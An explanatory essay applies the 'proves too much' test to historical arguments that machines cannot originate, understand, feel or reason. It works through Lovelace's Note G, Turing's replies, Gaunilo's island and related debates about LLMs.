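# The Proves-Too-Much Test Applied to Historical Claims That Machines Cannot Do Things

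## What people mean when they say a machine cannot do something

"No machine can translate well" sounds like "this program cannot translate well," but it also covers machines that nobody has built yet, so no number of bad translations could prove it. A bilingual person with the program can check the narrower claim in an afternoon.

An impossibility claim is a claim that machines of some kind cannot do something, as opposed to a claim that they do not do it yet. People have made claims of both sorts since 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have since argued that machines cannot originate anything, understand a language, reason as mathematicians do or learn as people do.

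Early work on machine translation shows how easily claims about an existing program get mixed up with claims about any possible program. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a Russian-English translation program in New York. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Anyone could see without a theory that it could not translate a newspaper. Six years later, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made a much stronger claim. The example was a story about a boy looking for his toy box, which contains the sentence "The box was in the pen." A human reader knows that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens, so the pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would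 let a computer work this out.

The word "imaginable" turns a complaint about the software of 1960 into a claim of impossibility. The same paper also describes high-quality automatic translation as a dream that will not come true in the foreseeable future, which is a forecast and a much weaker claim. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) returned to the stronger claim, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

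### Four scopes

The scope of an impossibility claim is the set of machines it covers. Four scopes recur in this debate: all machines, all digital computers, machines built by one method, and one current system.

The theological objection, which Turing (1950) set out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in order to reject, is an example of a claim about every machine. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to humans but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think, whatever it is made of and however it works. A single thinking machine of any design would refute the claim, but someone first has to decide what counts as a machine. Turing wanted to allow every engineering technique, but this could have counted human beings as machines, so he explicitly excluded people "born in the usual manner". The definition matters because if a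 human body is a machine, then a machine can do anything a human does.

Turing considered only digital computers. This restriction is less narrow than it seems, because digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. Storage and speed aside, it therefore makes little sense to say that one make of computer could never do a task that another could. To claim that no digital computer could do a task is to claim that no program for it exists. Bar-Hillel's remark about the pen has this scope. Turing's question has the same scope but is put positively. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether all computers would, or those available in 1950.

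One working program is enough to refute the claim that no machine can ever do a task. Establishing the claim is far harder, since the failure of a thousand programs doesn't show that the next one will fail. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish it, because computability is a mathematical notion. Such proofs exist for some tasks. Turing showed in the 1930s that no digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, can correctly answer every question of the form "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" According to Rapaport, nobody has produced a generally accepted proof of this kind for a human mental ability.

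Some claims are narrower and apply to only one method. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, could not explain the structure of human thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and Fodor and Pylyshyn saw nothing in a network that would guarantee this. They thought programs that manipulate symbols by rules were a better model of the mind, so only a neural network, not a rule-based program, could refute their claim.

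*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a dilemma posed against neural networks. Either networks fail at structured thought, or they succeed by implementing a rule-based symbol system, in which case the networks themselves add nothing new to the explanation. One test of the first possibility, the SCAN dataset, gives a network commands such as "jump twice" to turn into sequences of actions, then tries it on combinations that were not in its training examples. Early results were poor, but many later networks reached good or perfect accuracy. Millière and Buckner take this as tentative evidence that built-in rules are unnecessary. They add that researchers have to look at a network's mechanism, because scores alone cannot show whether it works in a new way or has built a symbol system inside itself.

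The narrowest claims are about one current system or the current generation of systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not then perform. These include household work with robots, projects that take several days without supervision, and mathematical problems that require novel insight. Claims like these go out of date quickly, and the one about mathematics was out of date before the year ended. A newer system's success makes a claim about an older system less interesting but does not refute it.

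To refute a claim that a present system cannot do a task, someone has to get that system to do it. The system's failure is weaker evidence for the claim than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the wording of the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something. Repeated failures may mean that the system lacks the ability or that the prompts were poor.

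Turing guessed that people move from the narrow claims to the wide ones because they see thousands of machines in a lifetime, each ugly and useless for any purpose but its own, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He thought many of these limits came from the very small storage capacity of most machines.

### Performance claims and inner claims

Claims that machines cannot do something differ in scope (which machines they cover) and in what the machines supposedly lack. A performance claim is about what an observer could see a machine do, such as translate a page or win at chess. An inner claim is about understanding, meaning or experience, and people who make one hold that no performance would settle it.

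Turing's list of things people said a machine would never do includes both "make some one fall in love with it" and "fall in love". The first is a claim about performance, and a user who fell in love with a machine would refute it. The second is a claim about the machine's inner life. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson drew the same contrast in a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes. He said a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, so that it could "not only write it but know that it had written it". Even an excellent sonnet would not meet that requirement by itself.

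Turing replied that the demand, taken to its extreme, makes other people's minds just as doubtful, since nobody can be another person and feel that person thinking. He expected most of its supporters to abandon it for this reason and accept a searching conversation as a test, as examiners do to find out whether a student has understood a subject or learnt it "parrot fashion". Many philosophers have not accepted this test. In 1980 John Searle described a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding any Chinese. Even a program that passed every Chinese examination would not refute Searle's conclusion. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that this argument is often taken to make no testable prediction. They try to derive predictions from the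 intuitions behind such arguments, and concede that the original authors may reject the results.

Evidence does sometimes bear on inner claims, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses like an adult because a huge team of programmers has stored a reply to everything anyone might ask. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. The way it produces its answers counts against it, and an engineer could discover how it does so by opening it up. So the claim that a machine "only looks up stored answers" can be investigated, though not by conversation alone. But there is no agreement on what observation would count for or against the claim that "there is nothing it is like to be that machine, whatever its mechanism."

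The word "cannot" also varies in strength. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious AI by strength. The weakest objections challenge only computational functionalism, roughly the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, and leave conscious computers possible. Stronger ones imply that digital consciousness is improbable in practice, and the strongest that it is strictly impossible. When the same sceptic is quoted in support of all three claims, it helps to check which one the argument supports.

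The people who built the machines mostly had performance in mind. The 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, which Rapaport quotes, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A critic who answers that the machine does not really understand may be right, but has not contradicted the proposal. Turing wrote that when someone describes how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, the listener is seldom impressed, because any method a machine can follow seems "really rather base". A claim about what the machine can do has then become a claim about what goes on inside it, often without anyone mentioning the change.

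### The machines in question

The arguments since 1843 have been about different kinds of machine. For about the first century the machine was a programmed calculator. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), described how punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, would specify which operations the Analytical Engine carried out. Babbage never completed it, but the electronic computers of the 1940s worked on the same principle. Turing described such a computer as a store that holds numbers and instructions, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that takes the instructions in order. A typical instruction adds the number in one position of the store to the number in another. A more important kind makes the next step depend on a result, for example by jumping to a particular instruction if a certain position contains 0 and otherwise carrying on. This lets the machine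 repeat a few instructions until some condition holds. The Manchester computer of 1950 could store about 165,000 binary digits, roughly 20 kilobytes.

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the late 1980s, used such computers to apply explicit rules to symbols that stood for words, objects or propositions. The Logic Theorist, a program shown in 1956, proved theorems in elementary logic, and its programmers wrote it after observing how people prove them. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) conversed using a complicated set of handwritten grammatical rules. If a symbolic program lacked a piece of knowledge, a programmer generally had to add it.

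A neural network gets its abilities from training. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers can read every weight and still not know what the network has learnt. Since nobody writes the network's rules by hand, arguments about hand-written rules do not apply to it. Arguments about every digital computer still do, because the network runs on an ordinary one.

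A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words: the model GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". To say that developers train a model to predict the next token means the following. They show it the beginning of a passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text of T tokens:

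$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that must predict the next word after "The quick brown fox", which is "jumps". The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability gives "jumps" a 1 in 32,000 chance, for a penalty of about 10.4. If a model gives "jumps" a 1 in 2 chance, the penalty is about 0.7. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that most major LLMs still start with this task.

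The training penalty depends only on the network's prediction, not on how the network arrives at it. Memorised phrases help with some passages, but in others, such as the last line of a calculation, the next token is the answer to a problem. Millière and Buckner therefore argue that knowing the training task is often not enough to determine what a trained model can do.

Next-token prediction is also only the start of training. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same task on a smaller, better set of texts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. In one version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the score. In another, used for mathematics and programming, the score depends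 on whether the answer is correct. The model still emits one token at a time, but the score no longer depends on matching a text that somebody wrote. Developers have used such methods to train reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

An agent is an LLM with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work towards a goal over many steps. A claim about what an LLM can do in a single reply may be false of an agent built on the same LLM, because the agent can run a calculation or look something up.

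### The test and the arguments

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also prove something known to be false, in this case that humans lack an ability they have. The test is to put a human in the machine's place and see whether the premises still hold.

The main arguments, by date:

- **1843:** Ada Lovelace writes that the Analytical Engine cannot originate anything.
- **1949:** Geoffrey Jefferson argues that no mechanism could feel, and that writing a sonnet without feeling is not enough.
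- **1960:** Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argues that no program can bring to translation the knowledge of the world that it needs.
- **1961:** J. R. Lucas argues from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that minds are not machines.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert prove limits on what simple neural networks, called perceptrons, can recognise.
- **1972:** Hubert Dreyfus argues in *What Computers Can't Do* that explicit rules cannot capture human common sense.
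- **1980:** John Searle argues with the Chinese room that running a program is not enough for understanding.
- **1988:** Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argue that neural networks cannot explain the structure of thought unless they implement a symbol system.
- **1989:** Roger Penrose argues that a machine can never emulate some facets of human thinking, in the summary given by *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*
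- **1990:** Stevan Harnad argues that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own.
- **2020:** Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.
- **2021:** Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues describe language models as "stochastic parrots".
- **2024:** Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable.
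- **2025:** Researchers at Apple argue from failures on long puzzles that reasoning models have basic limits.

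## How to test whether an argument would rule out humans too

Most of the arguments in that list fit into three lines:

1. x has property F.
2. Nothing with property F can do C.
3. So x cannot do C.

Here x is a machine, F is one of its properties, and C is the ability in dispute. The form is valid, so if the first two lines are true, the third must be too. People who argue this way usually give the first line and leave out the second. For example, "It can't be reasoning, it's only multiplying numbers" omits the general premise that nothing can reason if it only multiplies numbers, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The general premise applies to everything with F, so it applies to humans if they have F.

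### The four steps

1. Write the argument in the three lines above, and supply the general premise if its author left it out.
2. Put a human in the machine's place and change nothing else.
3. Ask whether humans have F and whether they can do C. If the answer to both is yes, the general premise is false.
4. If the author exempts humans, name the relevant difference, which is a property that humans have and the machine lacks. Ask what evidence there is for it, and whether C depends on it.

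In step 1, F should be the property the author relied on, in the author's own words where possible, because substituting a less plausible property would test a different argument. In step 3, if C is a task, the humans should have the same instructions, time and tools as the machine.

In logical notation, the general premise says that for every y, if y has F then y cannot do C:

$$\forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow \neg Cy)$$

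A single human who has F and can do C refutes this. An author who exempts humans by a difference D is really proposing a new premise, which covers only things that have F and lack D:

$$\forall y\,\big((Fy \wedge \neg Dy) \rightarrow \neg Cy\big)$$

Humans have D, so they are no longer a counterexample to the premise. But the author now has to show that the machine lacks D and that nothing with F can do C without D. Showing that humans need D isn't enough. For example, a person needs blood to add two numbers, but a pocket calculator adds without any.

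Sometimes humans do not have F, as in "It has no body, so it cannot know what a chair is." The argument then already exempts humans, and the tester can go straight to step 4 and ask whether knowing what a chair is depends on having a body. Sometimes humans cannot do C either. Turing proved that no computer can answer every question about what other machines will do, but this separates machines from people only if people can answer all those questions.

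### Four verdicts

- **Rules out humans:** humans have F and can do C, and the author gives no difference that exempts them, or gives one that humans turn out not to have.
- **Spares humans by an evidenced difference:** there is evidence that humans have the difference and the machine lacks it, and evidence that C depends on it.
- **Spares humans by an assumed difference:** the author relies on a difference, but some of that evidence is missing. The difference may still be real.
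- **Makes no claim about performance:** the conclusion is an inner claim, so nothing the machine does could refute it. An argument can get this verdict together with one of the other three.

### A short example

The argument "A computer only follows physical laws, so it cannot choose" has two premises. The first is that everything a computer does follows physical laws. The second, which is unstated, is that nothing can choose if everything it does follows physical laws.

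The next step is to replace the computer with a human, such as a woman ordering lunch. Her brain is made of cells, and nobody has found a brain cell that breaks a law of physics. She reads the menu, prefers the soup and orders it, and would have ordered the salad if the soup had run out. People ordinarily call this choosing. So she has both the property and the ability, the general premise is false, and the argument as stated rules out humans.

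Its author may reply that the woman doesn't *only* follow physical laws, because she also wants things. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether explaining an action by nerve cells rules out explaining it by wants. One argument that it does is that the nerve cells are already enough to cause the action. Many philosophers would rather accept that an action can have two sufficient causes than deny that wants make people do things. Jerry Fodor wrote that if wanting never caused reaching, "it's the end of the world". But if the woman's wants can explain her order even though her brain follows physical laws, then following physical laws doesn't by itself stop a computer from having wants, and the author would need another reason to think it has none.

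Another author may say that people have souls, which can act outside the laws of physics. This would exempt humans, but the author has assumed the difference without giving evidence that anyone has such a soul. A third may use "choose" to mean the feeling of making up one's mind. The argument then makes no claim about performance, so a computer that ordered sensible lunches for years would not refute it.

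A narrower argument does better: "This vending machine cannot choose, because nothing in it compares one option with another." An engineer can open the machine and check this, and a thing that never compares its options can hardly be said to choose between them. The argument doesn't rule out humans, since the woman did compare the soup with the salad. It also no longer rules out computers in general, since a chess program compares thousands of moves.

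### Gaunilo's island

The test is much older than computers. In 1078 Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove that God exists from the definition of God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that even someone who denies that God exists understands this definition, so the being exists at least in that person's understanding. He also held that it is greater to exist in reality as well. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of something greater, which would contradict the definition, so God must exist in reality.

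A monk named Gaunilo soon objected. His *In Behalf of the Fool* applies Anselm's reasoning to a lost island, said to lie in the ocean and to be more excellent than any other country. Anyone can understand this description, so the island exists in the understanding. It would be more excellent if it also existed in reality. If it did not, any real country would be more excellent than the most excellent one, so the reasoning implies that the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that if a man seriously offered this proof, he would not know who was the greater fool, himself for accepting it or the other man for believing it.

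The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* compares Anselm's argument for God with the island argument line by line. They have the same form, so either both are valid or neither is. If both are valid, a defender of Anselm has to find a premise that is true of God but false of the island.

Anselm thought there was such a difference. He argued that people can conceive of the non-existence of anything that has a beginning or is absent from some place, including any island, but not of the greatest conceivable being. He promised that if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything else, he would find the lost island and give it to them, "not to be lost again". In the twentieth century Alvin Plantinga proposed another difference. Knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything, but the greatness of an island does not, because one can always add another palm tree.

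The encyclopedia replies to Plantinga that an island may have a maximum after all, since past a certain point more palm trees make it worse. Anyone who still rejects the island example can run the argument on the highest conceivable score on a test that has a top mark. The same approach is useful well beyond theology. When an author exempts the first substitute, it is worth looking for a second one that the exemption doesn't cover. For example, if an author exempts people because they can see, the next substitute to try is a blind person.

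### Proving too much

The name "proving too much" came later. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi quotes several nineteenth-century textbooks that use the phrase, including one from 1879 that repeats the saying "he that proves too much, proves nothing". Mizrahi argues that the charge can mean that one of the argument's premises is false, that its conclusion doesn't follow, or only that the premises give inconclusive support. For an argument in the three-line form, it means that a premise is false, because the conclusion does follow.

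The blogger Scott Alexander praised the tactic in his 2013 Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much*. Suppose someone says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. You can reply that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either, so by the same reasoning you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander liked the tactic mainly because it is quick. In a debate where each side has three minutes, a bad argument wins if it takes four minutes to untangle. Finding an absurd consequence often takes a few seconds, even when the argument rests on difficult ideas about belief and proof.

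Alexander first described proving too much as a fallacy, which confused readers. He explained in the comments that the fallacy is making an argument that proves too much, and that pointing this out is a legitimate technique. One commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, added that the technique shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. Another, Sniffnoy, thought this was why the technique is so quick, since finding the mistake takes much longer. Bertrand Russell had likewise noticed that it is easier to feel sure that Anselm's argument and its descendants fail than to say what is wrong with them.

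This is consistent with finding the false line in step 3. Authors give reasons for their general premises, sometimes at book length, and the woman ordering soup doesn't show which of those reasons is mistaken.

### How the test goes wrong

The most common mistake is a false analogy. Someone says, "This machine runs on electricity, so it cannot get tired," and a critic answers that brains run on electricity too. But the critic has changed the meaning of "runs on," which the speaker used to mean "gets its energy from." Brain cells use electricity to send signals but get their energy from sugar, so the speaker's argument does not rule out humans.

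A commenter on Alexander's post, Gilbert, argued that every charge of proving too much depends on an analogy and that many of these analogies are bad. His example was the argument that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and the reply that marriage must then be wrong because some husbands beat their wives. Gilbert objected that treating people as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse of marriage. Alexander answered that treating people as objects was not part of the original argument, so Gilbert had found a better argument against slavery, but the first one was still bad. Alexander also pointed out that the Bigfoot reply changes only one word of the original, which leaves little room for a false analogy. Changing only one word is also a good rule when substituting humans for machines in an argument.

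However, two arguments can have the same grammar without being parallel. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, compares two arguments. In the first, Joe is famous, and anyone who is famous is rich, so Joe is rich. In the second, Sherlock Holmes is fictional, and anyone who is fictional is real, so Sherlock Holmes is real. Most philosophers would hesitate to call these parallel, because "fictional" and "real" don't work like "famous" and "rich". Govier concludes that people have to judge which features of an argument matter before they can put it into formal logic. Anyone using the three-line form therefore still has to judge what the author meant by F.

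A tester can also describe the machine at one level and the human at another. "The program multiplies matrices, but a person thinks about the question" compares the machine's smallest operations with the whole person. At the level of small operations, the person's nerve cells pass signals to one another. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, most people accept that the same human action has both a psychological and a neurological explanation. A sceptic who thinks that matrix multiplication leaves no room for reasoning must therefore either accept the same about nerve signals or explain why the low-level and psychological descriptions compete only in the machine. Concluding from a low-level description alone that something lacks an ability is sometimes called the redescription fallacy.

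This reply removes an objection to saying that the program reasons, but it gives no positive reason to say so. Computers also multiply matrices to draw video game scenery, and nobody thinks that doing so is reasoning. Sometimes the lower-level explanation also competes with the psychological one. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that training on people's descriptions of their experiences fully explains how a language model can produce such descriptions, whether or not it has any experiences.

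#### Opponents who accept the consequence

Some philosophers would say that the woman didn't choose the soup, because nobody ever chooses anything. They accept the consequence that was meant to count against their argument, which philosophers call biting the bullet.

Logic alone cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can argue validly from the same premise, that if physical laws rule out choice, then humans cannot choose. One side adds that physical laws do rule out choice and concludes that humans cannot choose. This is modus ponens (if A then B; A; so B). The other side adds that humans can choose and concludes that physical laws don't rule out choice. This is modus tollens (if A then B; not B; so not A).

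The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes a mathematical example from Timothy Gowers. If a fraction p/q squared equals 2, then p² = 2q². But 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so some whole number must be both even and odd. Mathematicians reject this and conclude that no such fraction exists. If a number squared equals −1, it cannot be positive or negative, because its square would then be positive, and it cannot be zero. In this case mathematicians accepted a number that is none of the three, and *i* became part of ordinary mathematics. A reader could not tell from the derivations alone which result to reject.

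The matter depends on which claim has better support. G. E. Moore answered philosophers who doubted the external world by saying, in effect, that he was surer of having a hand than of any premise in their arguments. The same answer works well when C is something like translating a letter, since anyone can watch a bilingual person do it. It works less well for "choosing freely" or "creating something truly new", because people disagree about whether humans do these things and about what the words mean. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that Moore's move can become a licence for fanaticism, because someone who is sure enough of a belief can use the move to dismiss any evidence against it. A tester should therefore point to evidence that humans can do C and not just call it obvious.

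Someone who accepts that nobody chooses can keep the general premise, but can no longer say that computers lack something people have. Most of the arguments since 1843 were meant to show such a difference.

#### Arguments that can be repaired

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parody such as Gaunilo's applies only to one formulation of an argument. A small change to the argument may escape it. One of Alexander's commenters imagined a father who says that his daughter's boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. The daughter answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Another commenter, Eric Rall, suggested two repairs. The father could say that criminals are more often bad influences than other people, so a criminal record is some evidence but not proof. Or he could say which crimes he means, since breaking an unjust law in protest is different from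 robbing liquor stores.

Someone arguing about machines can use either repair. Replacing "nothing with F can do C" with "most things with F cannot do C" saves the premise from a single counterexample, but the argument then becomes one about probability. Some properties are useless even as evidence. Govier discusses a writer who claimed that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. A critic replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. The writer could have repaired the argument by comparing marijuana users with people who had never tried it, but no such comparison is possible for water, because everybody drinks it. Following physical laws is like drinking water. Most things that follow physical laws, such as rocks and rivers, cannot choose, but everything that can choose seems to follow them too, so the property doesn't help tell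 the two groups apart.

#### When a bad argument has a true conclusion

Someone might argue that a toaster cannot choose because it follows physical laws, and nothing that follows physical laws can choose. This argument would also rule out choice in humans, so it is unsound, but its conclusion is true. Inferring that a conclusion is false because someone argued for it badly is a mistake known as the fallacy fallacy.

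Gaunilo objected that Anselm's proof of God would also prove that a perfect island exists. It would be an error to conclude from this that God does not exist, and Gaunilo, who was a believer, objected only to the proof. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes Gary Drescher's distinction between invalidating an argument, which means finding a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, and countering it, which means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Substituting humans for machines invalidates an argument that machines cannot do something. Countering the argument takes other evidence, and the best evidence is usually a machine that does the thing.

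### Passing the test

An argument that does not rule out humans can still be wrong. The test considers only humans as counterexamples, but the general premise also covers animals and all machines, including those not yet built. The first line may also be false. For example, someone may say that a program keeps no record of earlier conversations when its newest version does.

Even good evidence that C depends on a difference can mislead if all of it comes from living things. In 1900 one could have argued that a machine with rigid wings would never take off and fly under its own power, because nothing flies that way without flapping. This argument doesn't rule out birds, bats or insects, since they all flap their wings, and a bird that cannot flap stays on the ground. Every animal that anyone had watched take off supported the premise that powered flight requires flapping, but the Wright brothers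 disproved it three years later by using a propeller.

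## Lovelace and the claim that machines cannot originate anything

Lovelace made the oldest argument on the list in a few sentences of Note G, the last of her seven notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

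The note begins by warning that people tend to overrate something new and interesting, and then to undervalue it when they find they expected too much. Most of the rest is a worked example, a table of 25 operations by which the engine would calculate one of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. A formula gives each number in terms of the earlier ones, so the engine could calculate the next by repeating some of the same operations. Lovelace supplied the formula and the order of the operations, and the engine would have done the arithmetic.

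Lovelace credited the machine with more in her other notes. In Note A, she wrote that if the relations between musical notes could be expressed in a form the engine could work with, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". At the end of Note F, she suggested inventing formulas arbitrarily and having the engine work out results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement. She thought the engine could produce something nobody had seen before, so she can't have meant that by "originate". She seems to have meant that a person has to supply the method.

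Note G has a modest reading, that the Analytical Engine follows the instructions on its cards, and a strong reading, that no machine can originate anything. People usually put the strong reading as "a computer can only do what we tell it to do", but Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" does not occur in Lovelace's sentence.

Turing accepted something close to the modest reading. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", although the machines of her time did not seem to have that property. Turing agreed but added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so in principle it could have mimicked any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, Babbage's engine could too, and Lovelace was right only about the programs that people knew how to write in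 1843.

### The strong reading

In the three-line form, the strong reading becomes:

1. Everything a computer does comes from what people put into it.
2. Nothing can originate anything if everything it does comes from what others put into it.
3. So a computer cannot originate anything.

The same argument can be tested on a composer. Turing attributed an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. The composer got her genes from her parents and her knowledge of harmony from her teachers, and she has heard thousands of pieces by other people. She chose neither her genes nor her first teachers. If she writes a new melody, people still say she originated it, so the second line is false.

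A defender could object that this stretches the words "put into it". Nobody designed the composer's genes, and much of her experience came from the world rather than from a teacher with a plan. That is a real difference between her and a computer, but it is hard to see why originality should depend on it. László Polgár, a Hungarian teacher, decided before he had children to raise them as prodigies, and he taught his three daughters chess from early childhood. The youngest, Judit, became a grandmaster at fifteen. When she found a new move, nobody gave her father the credit. Even if a biologist had chosen her genes too, she would still have had to find the move.

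A better difference is how detailed the instructions are. Polgár did not tell his daughter which moves to play against each opponent, whereas Lovelace listed every operation for calculating the Bernoulli numbers. A clerk who worked through her table with pencil and paper would not originate anything either. This suggests a narrower premise, that nothing originates a result by following steps someone else worked out for getting it. The narrower argument still allows that humans can originate things, because of a difference supported by evidence, and it is right about the engine's Bernoulli calculation. But it doesn't cover every computer. The programmers of a neural network specify how it multiplies its weights and how training adjusts them, but they do not work out the steps that lead to a particular answer, and often could not.

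The strong reading, as people usually state it, therefore rules out humans.

### Turing's replies

Turing himself applied the argument to humans. He asked how anyone could be sure that their original work had not just grown from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying familiar rules. His question is a good reply to the argument, but it gives no reason to think that computers do original work. A critic could also answer that humans originate nothing either. Turing claimed only that the reply would parry the objection "for a moment".

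Turing then turned to a variant of the claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him very often, largely because he calculated what they would do in a hurry, for instance by assuming that the voltage was the same in two places. This refutes the variant as stated but doesn't show much about originality, since an old car can surprise its owner by failing to start. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That is fair, but it also means that surprise is better evidence about the observer than about whatever caused it.

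Turing's explanation of why people think machines cannot surprise them is the more useful part of his reply. He says they assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in working the consequences out. Someone who says that a program's output was "already in" the program makes this assumption. Every theorem of geometry is already in the axioms in the same sense, but people still credit Euclid's successors with the theorems they found.

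Turing's third reply was that machines could learn. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind instead of an adult's and educating it, partly with signals for reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done. The experimenter would try many child-machines and keep the ones that learned best, much as evolution does, but faster. Turing had built one and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange to say that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

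Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to respond as those few do. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

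In 1950 the learning reply was mostly a prediction. It is now the strongest of the three replies, because engineers do build systems by training them and because it challenges both the first and second lines of the argument. People still write the training algorithm and choose the training texts, as a critic may point out, but a school also chooses its timetable and textbooks, and its pupils may go on to think of things that are in neither.

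### Sonnets, strawberries and cream

Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion, also required that the machine not write it "by the chance fall of symbols". Ruling out chance is reasonable, since nobody is the author of a poem produced by drawing letters at random. Requiring emotion is harder to defend as a condition for originality. Scholars disagree about what Shakespeare felt when he wrote "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", but the sonnet would be no less original if we learned that he was bored and wrote it for money.

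Jefferson could fairly answer that he was asking whether a machine equals a brain, not whether its poem is new. His demand is then about what the machine feels, and it rests on his statement that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. Anyone who thinks the brain is a mechanism will ask why the statement doesn't apply to brains. Turing replied that by Jefferson's standard other people's feelings are just as doubtful. That reply was too quick, because people have the same kind of body and brain as one another, which gives them a reason to believe in each other's feelings. This reason exempts humans from the doubt, but nobody has shown that only that kind of brain can feel. Jefferson exempts humans by assuming that they differ from machines in this respect, and his argument makes no claim about how machines perform.

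Turing imagined an examiner questioning a sonnet-writing machine about that same line of Shakespeare. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Jefferson had called it "an easy contrivance" to make a machine signal feelings artificially, but Turing doubted that he would say this of a machine that kept up such answers. LLMs now answer questions like these easily, and philosophers still disagree about whether these models feel anything.

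The demand for real feeling also lies behind many of the things that Turing's contemporaries said no machine would ever do. These included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he attributed most of them to induction from the machines people had seen. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

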